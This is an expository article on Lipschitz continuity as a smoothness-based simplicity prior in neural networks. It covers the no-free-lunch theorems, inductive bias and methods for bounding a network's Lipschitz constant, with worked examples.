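# Input smoothness as a simplicity prior: Lipschitz continuity and Occam's razor in neural networks

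## Finite data leave many functions that fit

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, and they give different outputs for inputs outside the set, so a learner needs some preference among them. One such preference is for input smoothness, which means that small changes to a function's input change its output only slightly. Many researchers count smoothness as a form of simplicity and recommend it on the basis of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They usually define it precisely using Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much the output can change relative to the change in the input.

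### Networks, training and new inputs

A neural network computes a function. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image's pixels, and its output is a number or list of numbers, such as a price or a score for each of ten kinds of object. Each layer of the network forms weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple, fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters. The network is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the parameters together. Each setting of θ gives one function, so the network defines a family of functions, and training picks one of them.

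A training set is a list of inputs paired with the desired outputs, called labels. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the label. For numerical outputs, the loss is usually the squared difference. For classification, the simplest choice is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the training set is the training loss, which *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of the theory behind deep learning, calls "empirical risk". An optimisation algorithm, nearly always a variant of gradient descent, changes the network's parameters in small steps that lower the training loss.

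The aim of training a network is generalisation, which is good performance on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. Theorists make "the same source" precise by assuming that the training examples and future cases are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness, each a number between 0 and 1. Each mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier is any division of that square into good and bad mangoes. The shopper can count a classifier's mistakes on the mangoes already eaten, but cannot observe its chance of misjudging the next one, which is the quantity that matters.

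A function interpolates the training set when it fits every example exactly, including any noise in the labels. Statisticians long considered this a bad sign, and Belkin cites a popular textbook's claim that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Large neural networks are often an exception. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on test images, since there was nothing to learn. With the true labels, the same kinds of network fitted the training set almost perfectly and did well on test images. A training loss near zero can therefore accompany either good or poor generalization. Some cases fall in between. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes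 benign interpolation from a "tempered" kind, where the function is roughly right but visibly worse for having fitted the noise, and from a catastrophic kind, where it is wrong everywhere except at the training points.

### Three points and two fits

Three training examples are enough to show the difficulty: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). The first number in each pair is the input and the second is the label.

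Fit A joins the points with straight lines. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 until x = 3. Fit B is fit A plus 5 sin(2πx). The sine term completes one full wave between consecutive whole numbers and is zero at each of them, so fit B passes through the same points at x = 0, 1 and 3.

| Input x | In the training set? | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
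| 0.25 | no | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2.25 | no | 1 | 6 |
| 2.75 | no | 1 | −4 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The function A(x) + c sin(2πx) passes through all three points for any number c, not just 5, so infinitely many functions fit the data. At x = 2.25, the sine equals 1 and the prediction is 1 + c, which can be any number depending on the choice of c.

The training loss cannot separate these functions, because it depends only on their values at the training inputs. With squared error it is exactly 0 for fit A, for fit B and for every other c. Its gradient with respect to c is therefore zero, so gradient descent on c would leave c at its initial value however long training ran. Belkin makes the more general point that the training data alone cannot explain why some interpolating functions generalise and others do not, since all of them fit the data equally well.

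Adding examples rules out some functions but still leaves many that fit. A fourth example, (2.25, 1), would rule out fit B and every other value of c except 0. But A(x) + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2.25)(x − 3) passes through all four points for every c, and the same construction works for any finite number of examples. Holding some examples back as a check doesn't solve the problem either, because they eliminate some candidates but the remaining candidates still disagree everywhere else. Sterkenburg and colleagues call interpolation a textbook case of this problem, which is known as underdetermination.

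Many common neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces. With enough pieces, such a network can follow fit B as closely as desired while still passing exactly through the three points. So if a trained network avoids fits like B, it must do so for some reason other than being unable to represent them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems are the standard argument against the idea that a learner (a complete procedure for turning data into predictions) could find the right function from the data with no preference among functions of its own. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many targets (true functions to be learned) on which one has the lower expected error as targets on which the other does. The error counts only inputs outside the training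 set.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) presents the simplest form of the proof, which is a counting argument. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has observed the target at m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the data. At any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible output. If every target counts equally, any prediction for an unseen input is therefore right one time in k, whatever the data were.

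Their worked example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The observed values are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations, including about 15 quintillion for each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9. Like fit B, it is a plain function plus a term that equals zero at the observed inputs.

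Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Someone predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier days went. There are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. A rule that expects the past to continue and a rule that expects it to reverse therefore both have an average error of one half.

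The theorem's average gives every target the same weight, and the overwhelming majority of targets have no pattern. It therefore does not show that all learners do equally well on the problems people actually have. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Rao and colleagues had earlier observed that uniform weighting amounts to assuming a random universe in which learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that learners tie under that assumption. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also denies that the uniform average is meant to describe the world, and treats it as a tool for comparing algorithms.

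The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Wolpert argues that it is not enough to point out that real problems are not uniformly distributed, because as many non-uniform distributions favour a given learner's rival as favour the learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that anyone who declares all learners equivalent must justify the uniform weighting, and that Wolpert has not done so. They keep a weaker result that needs no weighting. For any rule that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly while another such rule does well. The weaker result is enough here, because it means that every such rule favours some targets over others.

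The theorem also assumes finitely many inputs and outputs, and a loss that meets conditions satisfied by zero-one loss but not by squared error. If a label is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, always guessing 1 gives an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3, so some guesses are better than others even with no information about which label is correct. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the three-point example, which uses real-valued inputs and outputs and squared error. The example does not need the theorem, because the construction of fit B shows the underdetermination directly.

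An inductive bias may still suit the world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks' inductive biases match it well. Ebtekar and colleagues would add that past success cannot be the ultimate justification for an inductive bias, because the counting argument applies to whole problems as well as single inputs. The problems solved so far are logically compatible with anything in the next one.

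### Restrictions and preferences

Such a preference is called an inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples. "Bias" is not pejorative here, and the term covers two rather different mechanisms.

A restriction excludes some functions outright. If a learner may use only polynomials of degree two or less, exactly one passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), namely (4x − x²)/3, and both fit A and fit B are excluded. The answer is now unique but may still be wrong. At x = 2 the parabola gives 4/3, while fit A gives 1. If the learner may use only straight lines, nothing fits all three points. This is underfitting, the standard risk of a small class of functions. The size of a class also doesn't determine which small class to use. In the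 example with 19 inputs, Ebtekar and colleagues compare the class of all straight-line functions a₁x + a₀ with the class of all functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes have 361 members, so size gives no reason to favour the one that contains f(x) = x over the one that contains its cubic competitor.

A preference leaves every function available and ranks them. Among the fits A(x) + c sin(2πx), a learner might take the one with c closest to zero. Given the three points, it would return fit A, but it could still return fit B if a later example were (2.25, 6). Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that preferences, or "soft inductive biases", are the better approach. Its running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them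 perfectly, and the straight line has the lowest penalty. If the data bend, the learner uses higher powers only as much as the fit requires. In tests on three problems of differing complexity, with training sets of various sizes, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty always did as well as or better than ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15.

Smoothness can serve in either role. A learner can exclude every function steeper than some limit, or it can allow all functions and select the least steep one that fits the data.

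### From Occam's razor to smoothness

Occam's razor is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Belkin gives the usual wording, "Entities should not be multiplied beyond necessity", and takes it as advice to prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For a learner, this is a preference in the sense just described, but the learner needs a measure of simplicity to rank explanations by it.

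Rosca (2023) argues for preferring smooth functions in section 1.2 of *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, a doctoral thesis at University College London. The aim of training is to find a function close to the ideal predictor on the training set, but often many functions qualify, and they behave differently on other inputs. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any guarantee beyond the training data requires assumptions about the data, the ideal predictor or both, and an inductive bias is a way to build in such assumptions. Following Occam's razor, Rosca often wants a bias towards simplicity, a search for the least complex functions that can explain the data. One way to formalise simplicity is to measure how much a function's output changes when its input changes. A function is smooth if small changes in the input do not produce large changes in the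 output. Of two functions that fit the data equally well, the learner should therefore prefer the smoother.

The rule selects fit A for the three points. Between x = 1 and x = 1.25, fit A is constant, while fit B rises from 1 to 6.

Rosca calls smoothness "one approach", which allows for other measures of simplicity. Rosca also argues that smoothness is a reasonable assumption in many tasks because, for example, a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog after a few pixels change. But a function can be too smooth, which the thesis illustrates with a curve so smooth that it misses the training data. Belkin's version of the principle is to select, among the functions that fit perfectly, the smoothest "according to some notion of functional smoothness". Belkin identifies the smoothest function with the simplest but doesn't specify the notion of smoothness. Rosca notes that the formal definition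 is often the Lipschitz condition or something related to it. The Lipschitz condition requires that, for some number K, the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs.

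## The definition of a K-Lipschitz function

A function f is K-Lipschitz on a set of inputs X if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂ in X.

If K is 2, for example, and two inputs are 0.1 apart, their outputs are at most 0.2 apart. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. According to the *Lipschitz condition* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he first considered it in an 1864 paper on the convergence of Fourier series.

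### The parts of the inequality

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the length of a list of numbers, so the norm of a difference is a distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which for single numbers is the absolute difference. The inputs and outputs can have different norms, since they are often different kinds of thing, such as an image and ten scores. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, list this freedom to choose both distances as one of the advantages of Lipschitz continuity.

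The set X is the domain. It might contain every possible list of 3,072 numbers, only the lists with entries between 0 and 1, or only the images very similar to one photograph. Enlarging the domain adds pairs of inputs, so it can raise the smallest K that works but never lower it.

The condition is a worst-case one because it must hold for "every pair of points" (Heinonen, *Lectures on Lipschitz Analysis*), including pairs unlike anything in the training data. A function that is flat almost everywhere but steep in one small region needs as large a K as a function that is equally steep throughout.

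If the inequality holds for K = 2, it also holds for K = 3 and K = 1,000. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which the inequality holds. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lipschitz constant* entry uses the term this way, but Rosca and colleagues use it for whatever K appears in the inequality. A network proved to be 1,000-Lipschitz may have a Lipschitz constant of only 3. The standard way to bound a network's constant is to multiply bounds for its layers, which often gives a K well above the smallest one.

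When the input and output are single numbers, the ratio |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| / |x₁ − x₂| is the steepness of the straight line joining two points on the graph. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds. For fit A it is 1, the slope of the rising part.

Fit B adds 5 sin(2πx) to fit A. The line joining fit B's points at x = 0 and x = 0.25 has a slope of 5.25/0.25 = 21. The slope between x = 0 and x = 0.01 is about 32.40. As the second point moves closer to 0, the slope approaches 1 + 10π, or about 32.42, where the 1 comes from fit A and the 10π from the sine term. No pair of points has a slope this steep, but any smaller K fails for some pair, so 1 + 10π is fit B's Lipschitz constant.

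These constants are for the domain from 0 to 3. If the domain is only the three training inputs, 0, 1 and 3, both fits have constant 1, because they have the same values there. A Lipschitz constant computed from the training examples alone therefore does not distinguish the two fits.

### Four test cases

A Lipschitz function can have corners. The absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz on the whole number line, since the absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers do. But it has a corner at 0, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1, so it has no derivative there.

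The square root √x has no corners or jumps on the interval from 0 to 1, but it isn't Lipschitz. The line joining the points on its graph at 0 and h has slope 1/√h, which is 10 when h is 0.01 and 1,000 when h is one millionth, so no K is large enough for every h. The function is still uniformly continuous, meaning that for any tolerance on the output there is one input distance that works everywhere. Keeping two inputs within ε² of each other keeps their outputs within ε. Every Lipschitz function is uniformly continuous, and √x shows that the converse is false. Some authors, especially older ones, also use "Lipschitz condition" for the weaker inequality |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ M|x₁ − x₂|^α, with α between 0 and 1, which √x satisfies with α = 1/2. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives "Hölder condition" as the more common name.

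The slope of x² between two points x₁ and x₂ is x₁ + x₂. On the interval from 0 to 3 this never exceeds 6, so the Lipschitz constant is 6. On the whole number line the slope is unbounded, so x² is Lipschitz only on bounded domains.

A step function that equals 0 below x = 2 and 1 from there on is not K-Lipschitz for any K on an interval with 2 in its interior. The inputs 1.999 and 2 are 0.001 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so K would have to be at least 1,000. Moving the first input closer to 2 increases the required K without limit.

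### Why the condition applies to a classifier's scores

A classifier's final answer, "cat" or "dog", is a step function of the image. It stays constant across a region of inputs and jumps at the boundary. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that splits the space halfway between two training points from different classes. This classifier has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope at the boundary is in effect infinite.

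Researchers therefore apply the condition to the logits, which are the raw scores for each class, or to the probabilities that the network computes from them. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), for example, a "1-Lipschitz classifier" takes its label from a 1-Lipschitz function with one output per class, but the label itself still changes abruptly from one class to another.

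K depends on whether it is measured on the logits or the probabilities. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the softmax, the usual function for turning logits into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work. If the logits are K-Lipschitz, the probabilities are therefore K/2-Lipschitz. A bound on the probabilities gives no such bound on the logits. With two classes, logit leads of 30 and 60 both give the winning class a probability of almost exactly 1, so the logits can change greatly with almost no change in the probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies their Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any predicted label.

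### The link to gradients

Derivatives can be used to check the Lipschitz condition on a continuous domain, where checking every pair of inputs is impossible. The gradient of a function with one output lists its slopes with respect to each input number, and the gradient's length is the slope in the steepest direction. Lipschitz functions can have corners, where the gradient doesn't exist. By Rademacher's theorem, however, a Lipschitz function on an open set (one that contains none of its boundary points) is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points where it isn't differentiable have zero total volume. A point drawn uniformly at random from a box therefore has probability zero of being one of them.

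Heinonen proves the theorem by starting from one dimension. Along any straight line, the function is a Lipschitz function of a single variable, which has a derivative at almost every point by an older theorem of Lebesgue. For each fixed direction, the slope in that direction therefore exists at almost every input. Heinonen then shows that, at almost every input, this slope equals the one computed from the gradient. Because there are infinitely many directions, their exceptional points together might fill a region. Heinonen therefore uses a countable list of directions that comes arbitrarily close to every other direction, then uses the Lipschitz condition to extend the result to the rest.

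If the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm. (Strictly, it is the least upper bound, since there may be no single largest value.) The argument has two halves:

- No gradient can be longer than K. A derivative is the limit of slopes between closer and closer pairs of points, and none of those slopes exceeds K.
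- If no gradient is longer than G, then K is at most G. Along the segment from x₁ to x₂ the output changes by at most G per unit of distance, so it changes by at most G‖x₁ − x₂‖ in total.

For a bound of K on the derivative to imply that a function is K-Lipschitz, the function must already be Lipschitz for some constant or be differentiable everywhere. The step function has a derivative of zero everywhere except at its jump, but it is not K-Lipschitz for any K.

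For a function with several outputs, the gradient becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. With Euclidean distances, the Lipschitz constant on a convex domain is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over that domain. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A linear function Ax + b has Jacobian A everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of A.

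Many networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and therefore have many corners. *LipBaB* (2021) and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) both explain why a calculation of K can skip these corners. At a corner, the Jacobian is replaced by the set of all weighted averages of the Jacobians nearby. An average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest matrix in it, so including the corners would not raise the maximum.

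Software can still compute the wrong slope at a ReLU's corner. Jordan and Dimakis write the function f(x) = x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has a slope of 1 everywhere. The programming library PyTorch treats the ReLU's slope at zero as 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. They prove that for almost all settings of a ReLU network's parameters, this kind of error cannot occur.

### A domain with a gap

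The gradient rule fails on some domains that are not convex. Suppose the domain consists of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], and f equals 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The derivative is zero everywhere. But the inputs 1 and 2 are 1 apart, and their outputs also differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. If the gap between the intervals were 0.01, the constant would be 100, and the derivative would still be zero.

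On a domain like this, the largest gradient norm is only a lower bound on K, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes. Jordan and Dimakis state their version of the gradient rule for any open set, but the example becomes a counterexample once the endpoints of its intervals are removed. Their proof uses the straight segment between two inputs, so it needs a convex domain.

The same example shows that a hard label can be Lipschitz when the domain leaves out the boundary region. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives a related result. If examples from different classes are separated by a minimum distance set by a number r, then some function classifies them all correctly by its sign and has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r within distance r of each example. This constant is smaller when the gap between classes is wider.

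### Local, global and bi-Lipschitz

A global Lipschitz constant covers the function's whole domain, while a local one covers only a chosen part, such as a small ball around one image, and describes the function's sensitivity there. Fit B has a global constant of about 32.4, but its local constant between x = 0.24 and x = 0.26, near the top of a wave, is only about 3. Fit A has a local constant of 1 on its rising part and 0 on its flat part.

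A function is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood on which the Lipschitz condition holds for some K, which can differ from point to point. On the whole number line, x² is locally but not globally Lipschitz. The same is true of standard self-attention, the operation that large language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. Luo and colleagues report that the known bounds on its local constant grow with the size of the input, and that no single K holds for all inputs.

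Even if the same K works near every point, it may not work on the whole domain. Heinonen gives an example on a plane with a slit cut from the centre outwards. The function keeps each point's distance from the centre and halves its angle, measured from the direction opposite the slit. It is 1-Lipschitz near every point. But two points on either side of the slit can be almost touching, with angles close to 180° and −180°, and halving those angles sends them to opposite sides of the centre. The function can change this much because any path between the points within the domain has to go round the slit. Heinonen's remedy is to require that every two points be joined by a path in the domain at most C times as long as the straight-line distance between them. A function that is K-Lipschitz near every point is then CK-Lipschitz on the whole domain. If the domain is convex, C is 1.

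The Lipschitz condition limits only how far apart outputs can be. A constant function satisfies it with K = 0 and ignores its input completely. A bi-Lipschitz function also has a lower limit:

K₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K₂‖x₁ − x₂‖, with K₁ greater than 0.

Distinct inputs therefore have distinct outputs, and the inverse function is Lipschitz too. Rosca and colleagues recommend the lower limit to avoid learning "trivially smooth functions". Fit A is bi-Lipschitz between 0 and 1, where both constants are 1, but not between 0 and 3, because its flat part gives many inputs the same output. No continuous function that turns every list of 3,072 numbers into ten logits can meet the lower limit, because some different inputs must share an output. The lower limit is better suited to a network's intermediate layers.

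### How K changes with the norm

The Lipschitz constant of the function 3a + 4b depends on how we measure the distance between inputs. With Euclidean distance it is 5, the length of the gradient (3, 4). If distance is the largest change in any single number, the constant is 7, because raising both a and b by 1 is a change of size 1 and raises the output by 7. If distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, the constant is 4, because a total change of 1 affects the output most when it is all in b. In general, as Jordan and Dimakis explain, the gradient rule still holds if the gradient is measured in the "dual" of the input norm. The largest-change norm and the sum of absolute values are duals of each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

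The Euclidean distance between two inputs of d numbers is between 1 and √d times the largest change in any single number. If the output norm stays the same, the Lipschitz constant for the largest-change distance is therefore between 1 and √d times the Euclidean constant. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and √3,072 is about 55. Changing every colour value by 0.01 moves the image by 0.01 in largest-change distance and about 0.55 in Euclidean distance.

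Two simple functions of such an image show both ends of the range. A function that returns one colour value has a constant of 1 under either distance. A function that returns the mean of all 3,072 values also has a constant of 1 under the largest-change distance, but its constant under the Euclidean distance is only about 0.018, which makes it 55 times smoother than the first function. A stated K therefore means little unless the norms are given too.

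### Three meanings of "smooth"

In calculus, a smooth function is usually one with many derivatives, which is a different property from input smoothness. Rosca and colleagues define a function as "n smooth" if it has n derivatives and the nth is continuous. They consider this kind of smoothness a weak inductive bias for a network, partly because differentiability is a very local property.

Functions can rank in opposite orders under the two meanings. Fit A has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but no derivative at its corner at x = 1. The function (4x − x²)/3 + 5 sin(2πx), which also fits the three points, has derivatives of every order, but its Lipschitz constant between 0 and 3 is about 32.7.

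In optimisation theory, a function is L-smooth if its gradient is L-Lipschitz. The function is usually the training loss, with the network's parameters as its input. If the gradient changes slowly, the slope at the current parameters stays approximately right for some distance, and theorists use L to work out how large a step gradient descent can safely take. The function x² is 2-smooth on the whole number line because its gradient is 2x, even though x² itself isn't Lipschitz there. The function |x| is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient jumps at 0, so it isn't L-smooth for any L.

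Smoothness in a network's inputs is different from smoothness in its parameters. In the one-parameter model f(x; θ) = θx, the Lipschitz constant is |θ| with respect to the input x and |x| with respect to the parameter θ. Rosca and colleagues consider only smoothness in the inputs. They sometimes call this property "Lipschitz smoothness", which in optimisation theory often means that the gradient is Lipschitz.

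## The Lipschitz constant of a neural network

By the gradient rule, a network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm its Jacobian reaches at any input. For fit A, we can find this value by looking at the graph. But an image classifier can have 150,000 input numbers, and nobody can check every possible image, so researchers usually settle for an upper bound computed from the weights. The standard bound is easy to derive but often far too large.

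### The product bound

Lipschitz constants multiply when one function's output becomes another's input. If f is K₁-Lipschitz and g is K₂-Lipschitz, then for any two inputs

‖g(f(x₁)) − g(f(x₂))‖ ≤ K₂‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K₂K₁‖x₁ − x₂‖.

So g(f(x)) is K₁K₂-Lipschitz, provided that the same norm measures f's outputs and g's inputs.

A network alternates between weighted sums, which form a linear function Wx + b, and activation functions such as the ReLU. The Lipschitz constant of the linear function is the spectral norm of the weight matrix W. The bias b doesn't affect it, because b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The ReLU has constant 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Most other common activation functions have constants near or below 1. Luo and colleagues list 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU.

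Multiplying these constants gives the product bound for a ReLU network with L layers of weights:

K ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace the bound to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Finding the bound takes little computation. The usual tool is the power method, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by W's transpose, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most.

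Many networks also have skip connections, which add a function's input to its output to form a block x + φ(x). The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so if φ is K-Lipschitz, the block is (1 + K)-Lipschitz. Fifty such blocks in a row, each with K = 1, have a product bound of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

### A network with two hidden units

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. It equals fit A between 0 and 3 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

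The product bound is √2 × √2 = 2, because each layer has spectral norm √2. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, x − 1), so moving x by 1 moves the pair by (1, 1), which has length √2. The second layer subtracts the second number from the first. It stretches the direction (1, −1) most, turning that vector of length √2 into an output of 2.

The slope does not reach 2 at any input, because the first layer moves the hidden units together while the second layer depends only on their difference. The slope is 0 when both units are on, since their changes cancel, and 1 when only the first is on.

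The product bound's error compounds with depth. Fit A's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and it leaves numbers in that range unchanged, so passing its output through a second copy of the network gives the same function. The true constant is still 1, but the second layer of the first copy and the first layer of the second merge into a matrix with spectral norm 2, so the product bound becomes √2 × 2 × √2 = 4. With ten copies, the bound is 1,024.

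### Misaligned layers and dead units

In general, the product bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after the activation function, with the direction the next layer stretches most. Activation functions do little to align these directions because they act on each number separately. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if the two directions are random and each layer stretches one direction much more than any other, each activation layer reduces the true stretch by a factor of about π, even when the choice of active units maximises the stretch. For a network with five layers of weights and four activation layers between them, the product bound would then be about 100 times too large.

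They also trained small ReLU networks on data with only two input dimensions, where a computer can evaluate the Jacobian on a fine grid and come close to the true constant. Their improved bound, SeqLip, accounts for the alignment between each pair of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
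| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound grew almost 600-fold from the shallowest network to the deepest, while the grid estimate less than tripled. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound was 36 million, and an approximate version of SeqLip reduced it to about 5 million.

Units that switch off can make the bound wrong by any factor at all. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give this example:

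y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound from x to z is 1000 × 1000, or one million. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is always 0, which makes the true constant 0. The second unit is "dead", meaning that no input turns it on, and we can't tell this from the spectral norms of the weights.

### Semidefinite bounds

A tighter upper bound uses the fact that the ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so a unit's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further. The two-unit network is small enough to do this by hand. Let Δ be the change in x between any two inputs, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs. Both p and q lie between 0 and Δ, so p(Δ − p) and q(Δ − q) cannot be negative. The network's output changes by p − q, and multiplying out the brackets confirms that

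Δ² − (p − q)² = 2p(Δ − p) + 2q(Δ − q) + (Δ − p − q)².

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. This proves that K is at most 1, and its exact value is 1.

The proof depended on finding multipliers for the two slope conditions, 2 for each, that made the remainder a square. For a larger network, a computer searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest K. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve in polynomial time. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the method as LipSDP. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest upper bounds of any method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but it and its faster variants still scale much worse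 than the product bound.

The hand proof doesn't use the biases, so it gives the same bound of 1 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which has the same weights but is zero everywhere. Kuang and colleagues prove that in some networks with d hidden units, changing only the biases moves the true constant from 0 to a number proportional to d, while the product bound stays fixed. A semidefinite bound has to hold for the worst possible biases, so it cannot shrink when other biases make the true constant smaller.

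Some of the product bound's looseness comes only from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ, so scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. Rescaling the first unit of the two-unit network this way changes the product bound to λ + 1/λ, which is 2 when λ = 1 and about 100 when λ = 100.

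Kuang and colleagues compared three upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling of every hidden unit took 31 seconds and lowered it to 21.94. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method, took 4 minutes 46 seconds and reached 17.88. Rescaling alone closed a little over half of the gap between the product bound and the semidefinite one.

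### The case for the product bound

Kuang and colleagues argue that looseness matters less when the bound is part of the training objective. In a large network, many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, and a penalty on the product bound favours settings with a small bound. Suppose two linear layers together return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. If the first layer multiplies one input number by 10 and the second divides it by 10, the product bound is 10. If neither layer stretches anything, the function is the same but the bound is 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that for any number of square linear layers whose product is the identity, the bound is smallest exactly when it equals the true constant.

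Real networks are not linear, so the paper also replaces the ReLU with a "quadrature" activation, which turns each number v into the pair (cos v, sin v). As v changes, the pair moves round a circle at the same speed, so the activation never switches off or shrinks a small change. The paper compares MNIST classifiers that use this activation with four kinds of ReLU network designed to satisfy semidefinite bounds, under ten limits on K from 10 to 100. The quadrature networks had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits, and one of the four ReLU designs had the lowest at the three tightest.

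Plain ReLU networks trained against the product bound had about eleven times the training loss of the best rival at a limit of 10, but beat all four rivals at limits of about 60 and above. So the new activation accounts for much of the advantage under tight limits. The differences in training loss barely affected accuracy on new digits, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit. The experiment therefore supports using the product bound as a constraint during training, which is different from using it to measure the constant of a network already trained without it.

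### Lower bounds from sampled inputs

A lower bound is simpler to compute. The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the spectral norm of the Jacobian at any input, so a researcher can compute that norm at many inputs and keep the largest. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, did this at the training examples and compared the results with the product bound.

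One of their classifiers had only two input numbers, so they could also sample its whole domain densely. The largest norm at a training example was 135.8, the largest among a million points spread over the domain was 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training examples lay close to those boundaries, so the estimate from the training set was close to the one from dense sampling.

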